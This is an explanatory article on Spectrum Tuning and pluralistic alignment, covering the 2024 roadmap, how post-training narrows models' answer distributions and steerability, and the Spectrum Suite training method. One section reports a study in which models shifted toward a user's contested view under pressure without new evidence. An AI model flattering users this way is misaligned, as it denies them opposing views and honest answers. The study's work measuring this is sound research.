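# Spectrum Tuning: training language models to cover many valid answers and adapt to different perspectives

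## What did the 2024 roadmap mean by a pluralistic language model?

Spectrum Tuning is a method for training language models to cover many valid answers and adapt to different perspectives. Sorensen, Newman and six colleagues at the University of Washington, Stanford, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon published it in the paper *Spectrum Tuning* in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They also released Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks that have no single right answer.

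The ideas behind Spectrum Tuning go back to an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, in which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) asked how an AI system could serve people who disagree with one another. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Sorensen (2025) told a Stanford class in *Pluralistic Alignment* that most of this work implicitly assumes a single set of intentions and values. The roadmap drops that assumption. In his doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) treats the roadmap as the agenda for the work that followed, including Spectrum Tuning.

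### How a model comes to favor one answer

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a question rather than storing a single answer, and each reply is a draw from that distribution.

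Developers first shape the distribution by pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is the negative log-likelihood −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Suppose 70 percent of the people who write about a question answer yes and 30 percent answer no. A model that puts 0.7 on "yes" has an average loss of 0.61. A model that puts 0.99 on "yes" has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss on every "no" is about 4.6. The model gets the lowest average loss by matching the split among the writers. Sorensen and colleagues base their theoretical argument on this property, but note that it can fail when a model overfits by seeing the same text repeatedly.

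Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but follows requests poorly, so developers add post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare responses, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the second model rates highly. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which can follow instructions and chat.

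The RLHF reward doesn't depend on whether a model gives each answer as often as writers do. If raters like one answer slightly better than the rest, the model earns the highest reward by giving that answer every time. Sorensen's example was that 7 looks the most "random" to human raters, so post-trained models almost always pick it when asked for a random number.

### One question, three kinds of pluralism

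Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish the roadmap's three definitions by asking whether a hypothetical city should expand its car-free streets. In this city, 50 percent of people want a broad expansion, 30 percent want expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current access.

An Overton-pluralistic model lays out all three positions in its reply. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people would accept it. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question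 x. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output for x is W(x), which can be a single reply that synthesizes the whole set. They mainly intended this for advice, which models often give confidently and inconsistently.

A steerably pluralistic model responds from a specified perspective. If the prompt gives priority to people with limited mobility, the reply's reasoning and conclusion should follow from that priority, and it might recommend expansion with exemptions. Formally, the model receives a question x and an attribute a, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and its response must be consistent with a or follow from it. A change in the reply is not enough, because naming a group in the prompt may trigger a stereotype of the group. Wu and Bodhwani therefore propose checking whether the model's answers move closer to those that members of the group actually gave.

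A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a specified population does. In a thousand replies, about 500 would favor broad expansion, 300 would favor exemptions and 200 would favor the status quo, though any one reply could be entirely one-sided. This suits researchers who want to simulate a population or try out a survey before paying to run it.

To measure the match, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the human distribution, Q the model's, and M the average of the two. Then

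JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over all answers of P × log(P/M). The result is zero when P and Q are identical and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds 0.69. A model that always recommended broad expansion would score about 0.22 against the hypothetical city. The square root of the divergence, about 0.46 in this case, is the Jensen-Shannon distance.

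The definitions can conflict. A model that lists all three positions in every answer cannot also give one position per answer, each as often as people in the city hold it. Sorensen and colleagues concede that one model may be unable to satisfy every definition, and that some settings don't call for this variety. A company running a customer support line, for example, presumably wants the same answer every time.

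The roadmap also describes three types of pluralistic benchmark. Multi-objective benchmarks report separate scores for several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of combining them into one. Trade-off steerable benchmarks test whether a model can shift between different weightings of those goals on request. Jury-pluralistic benchmarks model each rater separately, then combine the ratings through an explicit welfare function.

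### The roadmap's own experiment

The authors hypothesized that the post-training methods then in use could reduce distributional pluralism. Some evidence already supported this. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that post-trained models were less similar to the US public than their base versions, and Durmus and colleagues found that post-trained models concentrated their probability on a few answers where people's answers varied more.

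Sorensen and colleagues extended this to pairs of base and post-trained models from the LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3 families. They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national opinion surveys, and all 120 items of the Machine Personality Inventory, which asks how accurately a statement such as "Make friends easily" describes the respondent. Base models do not reliably answer multiple-choice questions when asked, so each prompt opened with three sample questions and randomly chosen answers. The researchers averaged the probability the model gave to each answer letter over five such prompts, then computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between the averaged probabilities and the distribution of human answers.

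| Model pair | US opinions, base | US opinions, post-trained | Personality, base | Personality, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA / Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA / Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

A lower score means a model's answers are closer to people's. Gemma 7B's score against US answers rose from 0.36 for the base model to 0.52 after post-training, and scores against Japanese and German answers also rose. Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart, so even the base models were further from Americans than Japanese respondents were.

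The one exception is GPT-3 on the personality test, where the post-trained model came closer. The authors advise caution about that pair of models because OpenAI by then offered only davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and outsiders could not confirm that gpt-3.5-turbo was trained from davinci-002.

A control experiment in the appendix helps explain the pattern. The researchers shuffled the answer labels in each model's distribution, which scrambles the opinions but preserves the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. The distance from US answers rose by 0.09 for both Gemma models, to 0.45 for the base model and 0.61 for the post-trained one, so the gap between them stayed at 0.16. For this pair, at least, post-training seems to have worsened the match more by concentrating the probability than by shifting the model toward particular views. The GPT-3 exception is consistent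 with this, because it is the only comparison in which entropy rose after post-training, from 0.82 to 0.90.

These figures cannot be compared directly with those in the 2025 paper. These are distances, while the 2025 paper reports divergences, which leave out the square root. Squaring the old figures would not make them comparable, because they are averages over questions, and the models and prompts also differ.

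The experiment also covers only one of the three kinds of pluralism. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) drew five replies each from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B to 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, and had GPT-4 sort the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly picked a side. The chat model mostly presented both, did so consistently, and wrote about eleven times as much. So distributional pluralism fell while Overton pluralism rose. The finding comes from one small model, with another model as judge, but Sorensen also listed increased Overton pluralism as an effect of current post-training in his lecture.

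### The three aims of Spectrum Tuning

The 2025 paper sets three aims for a model. They overlap with the roadmap's definitions but apply equally to poems, dice and politics.

In-context steerability is the ability to use new information in the prompt to override prior expectations and shift the output distribution. Sorensen and colleagues contrast it with capability elicitation, in which examples in the prompt bring out something the model can already do. For example, a few pairs of English and French sentences show a model that the task is to translate, using French it has already learned. Ten survey answers from a stranger instead give the model new information, which it has to use to revise its prediction of the eleventh. In Bayesian terms, it should start with a prior over the many people who might be answering and update to a well-calibrated posterior.

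This widens the roadmap's steerable pluralism, in which the attribute a was something with a name, such as a culture or a value. Here it can be any information in the prompt, including raw examples of a person's writing or draws from an unknown numerical distribution. The Spectrum Tuning paper reports that ordinary instruction tuning weakens this ability. The broader definition also includes predicting one individual's preferences, which Wu and Bodhwani class as personalization. They point out that success at this does not show that a model represents the disagreement in a population.

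Distributional alignment is how closely a model's answer probabilities match a target distribution. Sorensen and colleagues cite distributional pluralism as one case, where the target is a population's opinions. Other cases involve no population, such as drawing balls from an urn or simulating another random process.

Valid output coverage is the share of acceptable answers that a model produces over repeated sampling. Someone who wants story ideas, hypotheses or synthetic data may need hundreds of different usable outputs. There is no target for how often each answer should appear, so a rare answer counts as long as it appears at least once.

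This third aim is the hardest to place on the roadmap. Like Overton pluralism, it concerns a whole set of acceptable answers, but an Overton-pluralistic model shows one reader the whole set, while a model with good coverage produces it over many samples. A resident who asks once about car-free streets may still see only one of the three views. For this reason, Lake and colleagues count variety across samples as distributional pluralism. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise recasts distributional pluralism as coverage of the range of human responses. "Valid" is also an easier standard than "reasonable", because software can check whether an answer is valid for many of these tasks but can't settle which positions on car-free streets deserve a hearing.

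The two can still work together. One of the roadmap's suggestions for building an Overton-pluralistic model was to sample many answers and train the model to synthesize them. With better coverage, the samples would include more distinct answers to synthesize.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

One objection to Overton pluralism is that someone must decide which answers fall within the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and setting a minimum level of support, and they acknowledge that panels of expert annotators may not scale. Steerable pluralism has the same difficulty because someone must decide which attributes are off limits, and they give hate speech as an example. Broad attributes can also lead to stereotypes, so they suggest evaluating attributes in combination.

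Their general reply is that they never set out to say whom or what a model should align with. They wanted developers to state and defend choices that averaged ratings hide. That reply is fair but limited, because it leaves the political question to whoever builds the model.

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, develop this point using sociology. They ask for whom a view counts as reasonable, and note that any fixed list of views becomes outdated as contexts change. They propose that a model speak from social roles, such as clinician, administrator and patient advocate, each with its own obligations and sources of evidence. They have not yet built or tested such a system.

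A more practical approach is to ask people. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, including Sorensen, did this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026). They had 1,208 participants, representative of the US population, rate how well eight models' replies to 60 questions represented their own views. The researchers grouped participants by their ratings and scored each reply by the fraction of groups it represented adequately. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Post-training may have raised Overton pluralism, but on average the replies still did not adequately represent most opinion groups. The study also covered opinion groups in only one country, which is a narrower range than all reasonable answers.

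A related worry is false balance, where a model misleads its readers by giving a fringe position the same space as a well-supported one. The roadmap proposes stating the support or certainty behind each answer, but adds that the language models of 2024 were bad at this.

Distributional pluralism needs a target population, and there is no obvious one for a chatbot with users everywhere. Sorensen and colleagues leave the choice open and recommend that evaluators name the group they are comparing with. They also acknowledge that a model that faithfully copies a population will reproduce its harmful views in proportion, and they suggest first filtering out answers that fall outside a reasonable range. This again raises the problem of who decides what is reasonable. Ratto and colleagues add that inequality shapes survey results, so a model that copies them may perpetuate past exclusions. They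 see choosing and weighting populations as a policy decision that can't be settled with statistics.

Wu and Bodhwani turn this objection into a rule that any claim of pluralism must name both the behavior and the people whose judgments define success. To show why the people must be named, they give the example of two equal-sized groups answering a yes-or-no question, where 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second say yes. A model that swaps these figures still matches the overall 50-50 split, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Of the 70 works in their survey, only 29 specified both parts clearly enough to classify, and they found no qualifying study of Overton pluralism by country or subgroup.

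### Pluralism within a single conversation

All three definitions concern what a model outputs for a given question, but in conversation people also tend to reveal what they think. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that pluralism can then disappear because of sycophancy, the tendency of post-trained models to agree with the user. If a model agrees with the supporter of car-free streets and then with the opponent, its outputs look diverse when taken together, but it has shown neither person an opposing view.

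They want a model to state the limits of a view (scoping), point out conflicts between values (signalling), and change its position only when there is a reason to (repair). To test whether models do this, they wrote 198 two-turn exchanges in which a user makes a contested claim and then insists on it without new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73 percent of them, and human coders judged 18 percent of its revisions principled. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the exchanges, moved toward the user's view in 81 percent, and the coders judged 11 percent of its revisions principled.

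These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers wrote the prompts to apply pressure. The coders also had instructions to mark ambiguous revisions as capitulation, which biases the result against the models. But a 2026 paper, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, provides support using a different method. It compares models' open-ended replies with the claims people make in real discussions, and reports that Overton pluralism declines systematically once the prompt reveals the user's belief.

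A model that picks up a user's views from the prompt and answers accordingly is being steerable if the user asked for that, but may be flattering the user if not. The roadmap's definition assumes that someone has specified the perspective, and it includes no test for whether a passing remark counts as a request. The standard used by Vishwarupe and colleagues has a similar problem, since coders must decide which reasons are good enough to make a revision "principled". A model that changed its mind after hearing about a user's lived experience would fail under a rubric that accepts only peer-reviewed evidence but pass under a more permissive one.

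## What does standard post-training do to a model's ability to adapt, and why?

Suppose a prompt contains five film reviews, each marked positive or negative, and asks for the label of a sixth. A model trained on enough English can already tell praise from complaint, so the five examples only need to show it which labels to use. If the prompt instead lists the star ratings one woman gave to ten films and asks how she will rate an eleventh, the model can't determine the answer from its training alone, because other viewers gave that film anything from one star to five. It has to use her earlier ratings, so if she disliked three popular superhero films, it should lower its estimate for a fourth.

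The first task is capability elicitation and the second is in-context steerability. Sorensen and colleagues collected data for both, including IMDB film reviews and individual customers' Netflix ratings, and found that post-training affects the two tasks differently.

### Base and instruction-tuned models compared

The researchers ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on Spectrum Suite, whose tasks range from individual opinions to draws from random distributions. Each prompt held a description of the task followed by as many examples as fit into 1,024 tokens, all from the same person or process. They scored the model on each output in turn, given the description z and the k examples before it:

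loss = −log p(y_k | z, y_0, …, y_{k−1})

They then averaged the scores from k = 1 up to a maximum that varied by task, such as 21 for World Values Survey answers and 2 for long written opinions. For tasks with a short list of possible answers, they also recorded accuracy, meaning how often the model's top answer was correct.

Instruction-tuned models are trained on chats, so they might do worse when given a bare list of examples. The researchers therefore tried three prompts on each: a plain layout, a simple chat layout, and a chat layout with detailed instructions to imitate a possibly random process. They kept whichever worked best, which was the plain layout for Llama and the detailed chat layout for Gemma and Qwen. They tested the base models only with the plain layout, so the comparison if anything favors the instruction-tuned models.

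| Instruction-tuned compared with base | Comparisons | Worse | No significant change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Multiple-choice loss, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice loss, Llama | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Free-text loss, all three | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy, capability benchmarks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The counts in each of the two accuracy rows add up to one less than the published total. Two of the seven gains in the first row were on predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to what post-training optimizes.

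Instruction tuning worsened loss much more than accuracy. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1 to 40.4 percent after instruction tuning, while its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. A loss of 1.50 means a probability of about 22 percent for the answer the person gave, and a loss of 4.10 means less than 2 percent. The instruction-tuned model's top guess was right almost as often, but it left very little probability for the other answers. Much of the extra loss therefore comes from overconfidence. But overconfidence alone would not change which answer the model ranked first, so the 35 drops in accuracy show that the models also got worse at ranking the answers.

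Post-training degraded Llama less, with its loss on the same survey task rising only from 1.57 to 1.76. Both versions of Llama used the same plain prompt, so a difference in layout can't explain its decline. The gap between Llama and the other two models also suggests that the size of the decline depends on the developer's post-training recipe, though the experiment can't identify which part matters.

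The last row of the table is a control that tests whether instruction-tuned models handle prompts full of examples badly on any task. It repeats the experiment on eight benchmarks with right answers, including IMDB sentiment, grade-school science and graduate-level science questions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 cases and lowered it in 2, so the models had no general problem with examples.

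The control is weaker evidence of how much the models learned from the examples, since an instruction-tuned model can often do these tasks without them. The averages over k have a similar weakness, because a model that starts with a worse guess about the woman's taste would score lower even if it learned just as well from her ratings.

### Possible explanations

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three reasons for the loss of steerability, which they leave for others to test. Instruction tuning may give the model priors so strong that examples can't override them. It may also optimize too hard for tasks with a single right answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks. In an appendix, they suggest that reward maximization may also lead instruction-tuned models to concentrate their probability on a few outputs. These explanations are compatible, since any of the last three could produce the strong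 priors in the first.

When reward is the only goal, a model does best by always giving the top-scoring answer. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), this is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

In practice, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. They maximize

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀)

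where β is the inverse temperature. A larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure from the reward. The optimal policy, meaning the best way of assigning probabilities to outputs, is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and one earns 0.1 more reward, the odds in favor of that answer become exp(0.1β). At β = 10, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so the favored answer gets 73 percent of the probability. At β = 50, they are 148 to 1, and it gets 99.3 percent. With β = 50, the same reward gap can also overturn a strong starting preference, raising an answer from 10 percent to 94 percent.

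This explains why a model's usual answers narrow, but it doesn't fully explain why the model becomes less steerable. The formula applies to each prompt separately. A prompt that includes the woman's ratings is a different x with its own rewards, and a reward for predicting her ratings correctly would favor an answer that fits her taste. For the model to become less steerable, training on some prompts must change its behavior on others, which the formula doesn't cover.

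There is also evidence that much of the narrowing happens before training uses any reward. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version, built to reason before answering, lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. The "Instruct" version lost 38 percent during supervised fine-tuning, then another 23 points in direct preference optimization (DPO) and 5 points in reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent.

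Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model even without a reward, because when each prompt has one target answer, the model minimizes its loss by giving that answer a probability of 1. Karouzos and colleagues put more weight on the training data than on this effect, since the Think version learned from the outputs of only two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mix. But the Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned weights, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers, which users don't need. On one programming benchmark, only 38 percent of the drop remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. The study also measured variety across samples rather than steerability, so it doesn't show which stage makes a model harder to steer.

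### Training a model toward one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested steerability in models whose training they controlled. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question, about tolerance for uncertainty, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

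For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, or pole, for a total of twelve runs per model and method. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They left all questions about work and family, and a third of the other questions, out of training and used them to test the models.

A neutral prompt measured the default, meaning which answer the model picks when nobody specifies a perspective. A steering prompt stated a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer for both poles. These are the averages for Llama after supervised fine-tuning:

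| Llama 3.1, questions not used in training | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions toward both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default starts at 50 percent because the runs come in opposite pairs. The effects carried over to topics that weren't in training. On both work and family questions, the model chose the trained side 99 percent of the time by default, and steerability was about 1 percent. The model had evidently learned a general preference for one side, and kept choosing it even when explicitly told to do otherwise.

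The loss was much smaller when the models wrote answers in their own words. A second model rated the answers they gave when told to argue against the side they were trained on, using a seven-point scale where 7 means full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the models still leaned the way they were told. Training had used only multiple-choice questions, and some of the drop to 0.9 percent seems specific to that format.

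A model can have a strong default and still be steerable. DPO moved GPT-4.1 mini's default almost completely to the trained side at every β the researchers tried, but steerability stayed above 80 percent at β = 0.5 and fell below 25 percent only at β = 20.

The RLHF results match the formula on defaults. The share of trained-side answers rose from 52 percent at β = 5 to 92 percent at β = 1,000. At that highest setting, a reward model trained on simulated raters who split 75/25 still produced a 93 percent default, and a 55/45 split produced 70 percent, so a modest majority could become near unanimity.

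The RLHF results on steerability are harder to interpret. In multiple choice, steerability declined faster at larger β. In free text, the decline went with longer training rather than larger β, and the models under the weakest reward pressure were among the hardest to steer. The trained models also put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters on average, which makes the multiple-choice scores less reliable.

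### Can't or won't?

A model that ignores an instruction may be unable to tell which answer fits it, or may identify that answer and still choose the other. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues gave the models the same principles and answers but asked only which answer matched the principle. Accuracy on this task fell along with steerability, and most steering failures occurred on questions where the models also failed this task. This suggests that the models usually failed because they couldn't recognize the matching answer, though in a smaller number of cases they recognized it and still chose the other.

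They then trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone. Steerability rose to 95 percent, and on average the default mostly stayed in place (last column of the table). The default fell to 35 percent in one of the twelve runs, but in most runs the models regained the ability to take the other side without losing their trained preference.

This quick repair suggests that the models had not forgotten what the opposing values meant. The free-text results suggest the same, since models could still argue for a side they no longer picked. Their failures on the recognition test could also come from a habit of choosing one kind of option whenever two appear, which training on recognition questions would break. The researchers caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may transfer to the other.

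A smaller replication further complicates the link between recognition and steerability. The researchers trained models toward one group's answers on survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66 percent.

These experiments show that one-sided training can damage steerability, but not how much of the damage in released models it causes. Commercial post-training combines many goals and values, while each run here trained the model in a single direction on fewer than 260 questions. GPT-4.1 mini was still highly steerable after OpenAI's post-training, before the experiment began.

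The test also differs from the one in Spectrum Suite. Here the model has to follow a stated principle, which is close to the roadmap's steerable pluralism, whereas to predict the woman's next rating it has to infer her taste from examples. A model might do well at one and badly at the other. Dierking and colleagues considered Spectrum Suite but decided against it because its tasks are built around individuals, and the researchers needed the same perspective to recur across many questions.

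### Setting the mix of views in advance

Recognition training leaves the one-sided default in place. For questions where a developer wants several views to appear by default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a value dimension and a target distribution q over positions on it, and training subtracts a second penalty from the RLHF objective:

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀) − (1/η) × KL(p‖q)

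Here p is the distribution of positions in the model's answers, and a smaller η enforces the target more strictly. In the earlier example, the less-favored answer disappears as β grows. If the two answers express different views, the target is an even split, and η = 1, then the favored view's share instead approaches 52.5 percent as β grows.

One language model judges which prompts involve the chosen dimension, and another places each answer on a seven-point scale. The researchers tried this in two runs, each rewarding one side of one dimension while setting a target for another. In the first run, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 percent, and divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82 to 91 percent and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The second run improved less because many of its questions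 involved both dimensions, so the two goals partly conflicted.

The method pools answers across all relevant prompts, so a model could satisfy it while giving the same one-sided answer to a question every time, as long as it favored the other side on other questions in the right proportion. This requirement is weaker than the roadmap's distributional pluralism, which concerns the spread of answers to each question.

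Stance-distribution matching also has a different aim from Spectrum Tuning. It makes chosen views appear in proportions the developer sets in advance when the user gives no direction. The researchers have not yet tested whether a model trained this way remains steerable. Spectrum Tuning tries to produce a model that can work out the right distribution from whatever description or examples the prompt contains, including for a person or process it has never encountered.

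## How does Spectrum Tuning train a model?

Spectrum Tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning that uses the same loss function as pretraining, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. It differs from ordinary post-training mainly in its data and in the tokens that count toward the loss. The data come from people and processes that give varied answers.

### What Spectrum Suite contains

Sorensen and colleagues turned more than 40 data sources into more than 90 tasks and 50,100 sequences. Each sequence is a single document, usually about one person or one process. It describes the task and then gives a series of examples. Every example has an output, and some have an input before it. For a survey respondent, the inputs are questions and the outputs are that person's answers. Haikus need no inputs, so the sequence is a description followed by a series of haikus. Of the sequences, 47.2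 percent have multiple-choice outputs, 41.6 percent have free text and 11.2 percent have numbers.

| Kind of data | Example tasks, with number of sequences |
|---|---|
| Judgments that vary between people | Votes in online town halls (7,452), answers to US opinion surveys (3,000), Netflix ratings (1,000) |
| Interchangeable texts | Posts from a Reddit debate forum (1,159), haikus (600), US baby names (500) |
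| Random draws | Coin flips (1,000), numbers from a normal distribution (1,000), shuffled cards (100) |
| Reasoning under uncertainty | The number game (606) |

The number game comes from cognitive science. A person sees a few numbers from a hidden set and says whether another number belongs to it. In one sequence, the person saw 48, 78, 38 and 98 and said that 90, 41 and 10 did not belong. More than one rule fits these answers, including "numbers ending in 8", so a model can't be certain what the person will say next.

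Much of the suite models individuals, both because many applications need a model to adapt to one particular user and because each person is a different process to infer. A survey with 3,000 respondents therefore gives the model 3,000 separate problems. To build such sequences, Sorensen and colleagues looked for datasets that record who gave each answer, especially those where disagreement is expected rather than treated as error.

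They describe how they built the training data as somewhat ad hoc. They generally limited each source to one or two thousand sequences to keep the data varied, but made exceptions. The town-hall votes make up about 19 percent of the training data, and computer-generated random draws another 17 percent.

The researchers used 38,800 sequences for training and kept 11,300 for testing. The test sequences come from eight sources not used in training, so a model can't do well by remembering a particular survey. But some kinds of task appear in both sets. The training data include American opinion surveys and people's preferences between chatbot replies, while the test data include the World Values Survey and chatbot preferences from a different website. Some test tasks, such as predicting how well a chemical dissolves in water, have no close counterpart in training, but many test whether the model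 can handle a familiar kind of task from a new source.

### The algorithm

Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task and one of its sequences, such as one customer's Netflix ratings.
2. Shuffle the examples into a random order.
3. Start the document with the description 80 percent of the time, and leave it out the other 20 percent.
4. Add the shuffled examples, with markers that label each part as a description, input or output and an end marker after each output. The whole document can have up to 1,024 tokens.
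5. Compute the loss on the outputs and their end markers only. If the description is missing, skip the first output too.
6. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss.

For a document with description z, inputs x and outputs y, the loss is

loss = −Σ log p(y_k | z, x_0, y_0, …, x_{k−1}, y_{k−1}, x_k)

where the sum runs over all the outputs, starting from k = 0. Without a description, it starts from k = 1.

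The model is given the inputs, but they don't count toward the loss, because the goal is to predict a person's answers rather than the survey's questions. The loss on end markers teaches the model where an answer stops. When the description is missing, the model has to infer the task from the examples, so it has little basis for predicting the first output. This is a good reason to skip the loss there.

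Training makes only one pass through the data, called an epoch, so that the model doesn't overfit by memorizing individual respondents' answers.

### What the first output teaches

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description and perhaps an input. Suppose the description says the answers come from a US resident, and 70 percent of US residents would answer yes to the first question. As in pretraining, the model gets the lowest average loss by assigning yes a probability of 70 percent.

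The general rule is

average loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where P is the true distribution, Q is the model's, and H(P) is the entropy of P. The model can't change H(P), which is 0.611 in this example. It can only reduce the second term, which is zero when Q equals P and 0.778 when the model predicts yes with a probability of 99 percent.

Each survey sequence contains one person's answers, and different sequences come from different people. To predict the first answer in a sequence, the model has to learn how the described population answers, because it has no information about the individual yet. In Sorensen's example of a UK opinion task, the first prediction should match the answers of UK residents in general, and later predictions should match those of the particular resident. The same data can therefore train a model in both distributional alignment and in-context steerability.

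Training on the first output also encourages coverage. Countless haikus are possible, and the model can't predict which one comes next. The loss, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the model incurs a large loss if it all but rules out the haiku that appears. Putting probability on text that isn't a haiku also raises the loss, because it leaves less for valid outputs. A base model's pretraining does more to encourage spreading probability beyond valid answers, because an ordinary web page could continue in many other ways.

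### What later outputs teach

From the second output on, the model can also use the examples it has already seen. Take a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance. After h heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Before any tosses this gives 1/2, and after three heads in four tosses it gives 4/6, or about 67 percent.

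| Prediction for heads after three heads in four tosses | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50 percent, ignoring the tosses | 0.693 |
| 67 percent, the Bayesian answer | 0.637 |
| 75 percent, copying the observed frequency | 0.654 |
| 99 percent, jumping to a conclusion | 1.542 |

The model gets the lowest loss by moving its prediction as far as the evidence justifies. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, the formula gives 74.5 percent, because the tosses outweigh the prior. The model isn't given this formula, so it has to learn from many coins how quickly to update, and from many Netflix customers how much three low ratings reveal about a person's taste. Its updates depend on the mix of coins and people in the training data, so they could be too large or too small for a very different mix.

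Shuffling the examples helps with this because their order then carries no information. The model can learn that order does not matter and that the same process produces every output in a document. Neither is true of ordinary text, where sentences build on one another and the subject changes.

Sorensen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a task that asks for random Asian countries, without repeats. They shuffle a list of the countries, so that it might begin with Brunei, Lebanon and Singapore, and train the model on it. If the list has 48 countries, the model minimizes its average loss by giving each one a probability of 1/48 for the first output, then 1/47 for each remaining country, and so on. An alphabetical list would teach the model to start with Afghanistan every time.

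When asked repeatedly to name a country, an instruction-tuned model often gives the same one. A base model usually gives a valid country, but favors those that appear often in its training text. Spectrum Tuning pushes the model toward choosing evenly among valid countries. This is the researchers' best intuition for why the method improves diversity and distributional alignment. They say it holds "in the limit", which actual training falls well short of.

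### How it differs from instruction tuning and MetaICL

Ordinary instruction tuning also computes loss only on outputs, but it usually trains on one target response per prompt and aims to produce a helpful reply. Spectrum Tuning puts many outputs from the same process in one document and trains the model to predict their distribution. It also works without inputs, whereas a chat model always needs a user message.

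A method from *MetaICL* (2021) is closer to Spectrum Tuning. It trains a model to learn from examples in its prompt. Each training step samples a task and k + 1 examples (k is typically 16), puts the first k in the prompt and trains the model to predict the output of the last one. At test time, the model gets k examples of a task that wasn't in its training.

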